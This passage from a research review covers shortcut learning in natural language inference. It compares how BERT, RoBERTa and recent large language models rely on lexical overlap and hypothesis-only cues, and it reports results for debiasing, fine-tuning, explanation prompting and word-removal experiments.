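| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 83.7 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 84.3 |

RoBERTa-large beat untreated BERT-base by 16.2 points on HANS, 7.8 on the SNLI hard set and 5.3 on the surface patterns. The most successful single treatment gained 7.2 points on HANS but lost accuracy on both hypothesis-only tests. Even BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, matched or beat the results in the last column on every test except HANS, where it was 0.6 points behind.

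Additional pretraining seems to have helped more than size alone. RoBERTa-base is only slightly larger than BERT-base but was trained on far more text, and it outscored BERT-large on every test in the table. RoBERTa-large did worse than RoBERTa-base on the surface patterns, but only by about six of 370 pairs.

The errors are less encouraging about hypothesis-only cues. From BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, errors fell by 39% on ordinary MNLI pairs and 45% on HANS, but only 28% on the SNLI hard set and 20% on the surface patterns. If the larger model had relied much less on hypothesis-only cues, its errors should have fallen most where those cues mislead. Some of the remaining errors may come from mislabelled pairs, which no model can get right by understanding them. Still, the gains on the SNLI hard set and the surface patterns look more like general improvement than reduced reliance on these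 cues.

### Model size and other strategies on HANS

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained a wider range of models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They used two training programs, a standard one from the software library Hugging Face and one of their own. The scores are average accuracies in percent:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
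|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 66.6 | 69.2 |

The smallest BERT models all stayed near 50%, whatever their size. ALBERT did well with only 11 million parameters, which its layers share, so size isn't the only thing that matters.

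Changing the training program changed BERT-base's score by 15 points, as much as the gain He and colleagues reported for debiasing. Training length may explain part of the difference. Bhargava and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning improves results on HANS, and they trained BERT-base for four epochs with their own program.

Besides model size, they tried four strategies, and three failed:

- **Separate encoding:** encoding the premise and hypothesis separately, so that the model cannot compare individual words directly, gave 51–53% on HANS.
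- **Adapters:** training small added components while leaving the pretrained weights fixed gave 75.9% with RoBERTa-large, four points less than ordinary fine-tuning.
- **Projection:** the bag-of-words method of Zhou and Bansal gave 50.6% on HANS and only 56.3% on MNLI when applied to BERT-base.

The fourth strategy was to train on examples that the model had found hard. Bhargava and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS when trained on a subset of about a quarter of the data, but lost its gain on HANS when they added another 13%. They found no such subset for BERT-base.

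Bhargava and colleagues also looked for signs of the overlap artifact when a model is unsure. They inserted, deleted, substituted or swapped random characters in 30% of the content words in training pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence. This leaves fewer exact word matches, so a model that relies on overlap should answer "entailment" less often. Instead, accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions. They suggest that the damaged words hid the subtler evidence against entailment, so the models relied on the overlap that remained. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it shows that a model can do fairly well on HANS and still favor one label when it is unsure.

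### Fine-tuning large language models

Large language models such as GPT-4o can attempt NLI from written instructions, without training on MNLI or SNLI. Fine-tuning them on these datasets could therefore teach them to rely on artifacts they had not relied on before.

In May 2025, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned three commercial models on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on eleven other NLI test sets. They called six of these sets challenging, including the adversarially written ANLI. The other five include MNLI. For comparison, they trained DeBERTa-large, an encoder like BERT, on all of SNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent:

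| Model | SNLI | Six challenging sets | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before fine-tuning | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Command R, fine-tuned | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| DeBERTa-large, trained on all of SNLI | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

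The fine-tuned language models scored 11 to 17 points higher than DeBERTa-large on the challenging sets, with less than 2% as many training pairs. Yet fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on these sets by 5 points and Gemini's by 11. The models may have learned SNLI's artifacts, or only adapted to its short photo captions. None of the eleven test sets isolates a cue, so the scores fit both explanations.

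Customers of these companies cannot change the training loss, so they cannot use methods such as the product of experts. Stacey and colleagues instead replaced up to 15% of the training pairs. Choosing pairs that GPT-4o-mini was uncertain about raised its average by 1.5 points on the challenging sets and 0.7 on the others. Choosing pairs that it had misclassified did not help, probably because many were mislabelled. In samples of 50 pairs, Stacey and colleagues disagreed with the label on 54% of the misclassified pairs and 24% of the uncertain ones.

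Replacing pairs with short ones written by GPT-4o-mini itself raised accuracy by 3.7 points on the five other sets, but lowered it from 61.4% to 52.0% on a set of implied entailments, where the premise suggests the hypothesis without stating it. Longer and more complex generated pairs avoided this loss. They raised both averages for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, but lowered Command R's average on the challenging sets by 1.2 points.

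Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, come closer to debiasing a large language model against a named artifact. They fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 MNLI pairs and used each pair in three versions. One is the ordinary pair. The second begins with good advice, including a warning not to answer "entailment" merely because the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. The third begins with bad advice, which tells the model to follow the overlap rule. Training minimises

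loss = L₀ + λ × (L₊ − γ × L₋)

where L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the prediction losses on the ordinary version, the one with good advice and the one with bad advice. The weight λ sets the strength of the treatment, and γ is 0.1. The minus sign discourages the model from giving the correct label after reading bad advice. At test time, the model gets no advice at all.

The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with simply putting the good advice in front of every training pair (accuracy in percent):

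| Model | Training | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 99.9 | 39.2 | 92.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Good advice only | 98.9 | 42.3 | 91.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Good and bad advice | 98.7 | 47.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 99.2 | 45.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Good advice only | 99.5 | 43.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Good and bad advice | 99.0 | 50.3 | 92.9 |

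The treatment did more than make the models answer "entailment" less often. LLaMA's wrong "entailment" answers on HANS fell by 14%, while its correct ones fell by only 1%. But the gains are moderate, and Gao and colleagues give no standard deviations for them.

Without debiasing, LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base, classified 92% of MNLI pairs correctly, though probably with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. It still labeled 61% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS as entailed. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that language models often assigned a low probability to the correct answer on such pairs after ordinary fine-tuning. Its method, which balances the training data, made this less common.

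### Explanations in the prompt

A language model can also learn from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave five models eight SNLI pairs as examples. The ordinary prompt included only the label for each pair. Their version added three explanations per pair, written by GPT-4o, with one arguing for each label, and required the model to write such explanations for the new pair before choosing an answer.

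They tested overlap with HANS and hypothesis-only cues with the surface patterns that Liu and colleagues had used. They also ran a separate negation test and the stress tests. Each cell gives accuracy in percent with the ordinary prompt and then with explanations, averaged over four sets of examples:

| Model | SNLI | HANS | Negation | Surface patterns | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 → 90.3 | 88.1 → 88.9 | 76.0 → 78.8 | 77.9 → 83.8 | 78.3 → 82.4 |
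| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 → 82.7 | 86.9 → 88.4 | 75.4 → 76.6 | 80.7 → 80.3 | 84.3 → 85.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 → 84.0 | 73.1 → 85.4 | 74.3 → 76.1 | 72.9 → 83.7 | 80.5 → 82.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.5 → 80.5 | 81.0 → 84.5 | 74.2 → 77.7 | 71.6 → 78.4 | 74.3 → 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59.6 → 66.1 | 74.7 → 81.7 | 64.7 → 70.5 | 62.7 → 68.7 | 66.0 → 68.1 |

Nineteen of the 20 challenge scores rose. This is the most consistent improvement across artifacts in any of these studies, and the method does not require specifying any artifact. Some of the changes are too small to matter, such as GPT-4o's 0.8-point change on HANS, where its scores had a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points.

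Scale alone had not solved the problem with hypothesis-only cues. GPT-4o scored much higher than RoBERTa-large on HANS, but with the ordinary prompt it scored 77.9% on the surface patterns, slightly less than RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large had an advantage there because it was trained on MNLI, the source of those pairs.

Explanations may also change how readily a model gives each answer. SNLI accuracy fell for four of the five models, by up to seven points. On a sample of ANLI pairs, Honda and Oka compared GPT-4o's answers with those it gave when the examples explained only the correct label. Of the 42 answers that differed, 24 changed from "neutral" to another label and 14 changed to "neutral". Such shifts could also explain some of the gains on HANS, for which Honda and Oka report only overall accuracy.

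Much of the benefit of explanations may come from reasoning before answering. On the first round of ANLI, GPT-4o scored 70.7% with the ordinary prompt, 74.9% when also told to think step by step, and 77.4% with explanations for every label.

Testing one cue at a time may make models look more robust than they are. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tested three language models on HANS and on two datasets, one combining three biases and the other five. All three models did much worse on the combined datasets, and worst on the one with five biases. Larger models generally did better, and debiasing methods usually beat plain prompts, but scores with five biases remained low.

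### Removing words from the input

On most ordinary pairs, a model gets the same answer from the meaning and from the cues, so its accuracy doesn't show which it used. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore removed words that a reader would need and measured how much accuracy eight language models retained on MNLI and ANLI.

Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

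R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged pairs − chance) / (accuracy on intact pairs − chance)

With three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 70% retains (70 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3), or about 65%.

Damaged input can also push a model towards one label. With nouns removed from the input, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of MNLI pairs the same label. Where they had access to the label scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest. This raised DeepSeek's retained share on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

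The table shows the percentage that each model retained without nouns. The last two columns cover new test pairs written for the study.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New pairs, MNLI style | New pairs, no known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
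| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |

The systems that answer directly retained 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, retained nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system retained at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but the ratio for Mistral Large 3 is about 1.6. They tested Grok on 400 pairs per dataset, so its result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

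Model size made little difference to the share retained. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and they retained almost the same share on MNLI even though the larger one scored ten points higher on intact ANLI pairs. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) likewise found that, in other kinds of text classification, larger models are not reliably more robust to shortcuts.

Results on MNLI and ANLI might differ because the models had memorised MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo's public pretraining data and found 21% of MNLI's premises and 72% of those in the first round of ANLI. Performance was no more robust on pairs whose premises appeared in the data than on other pairs.

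Hypothesis-only cues explain more of the difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MNLI by whether a simple hypothesis-only classifier got a pair right, which indicates that the hypothesis contains usable cues. Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on the pairs the classifier got right than on the rest. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", accuracy fell more on the pairs the classifier got right. Both OLMo models and Qwen3.8 showed this pattern, but the other models did not do so consistently on MNLI.

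No model can have memorised the new test pairs, because their premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or with instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then checked the labels. Of the 368 pairs that remained, 168 are in MNLI's style and 148 are cue-free. The other 52 each consist of an old version of a Wikipedia sentence and a revised one.

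When the nouns were removed, all eight language models retained more on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed in all seven models tested, which retained 42–59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62–74% on the cue-free ones. The eight models were tested on the same small set of pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, but length alone seems unlikely to produce the reversal.

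These results show that current models can use hypothesis-only cues when other information is missing, but not how often they do so when the pair is intact. Every model scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free pairs, so they can all make these inferences without the known cues. A model might use the meaning of the pair whenever it can and the cues only when it can't. The study does not measure reliance on overlap, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest may explain some of the differences between models.

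### No test of a second artifact

No published study appears to debias a large language model against one named NLI artifact and test it on another, although such a result could be in the appendix of a paper on a different subject. Gao and colleagues targeted overlap but tested only on HANS and ordinary MNLI pairs. Honda and Oka tested several artifacts but did not target any. Ravichander and colleagues included DeBERTa-large in their planted-cue experiments, but that model is an encoder, and their evidence on its use of the hidden cue is ambiguous.

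*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, lists how coexisting shortcuts affect one another as a topic for future research. The gap may exist partly because work on debiasing still often uses small models. For example, *UNMASK* (August 2026) compared debiasing methods on HANS using BERT and RoBERTa. Its product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, with a standard deviation of about four points over three runs.

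The necessary tests already exist. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) brings together NLI test sets for the three HANS rules, negation, the position of irrelevant text and writing style. A researcher could also test Gao and colleagues' models on the surface patterns and compare the results with those of the same models after ordinary fine-tuning.
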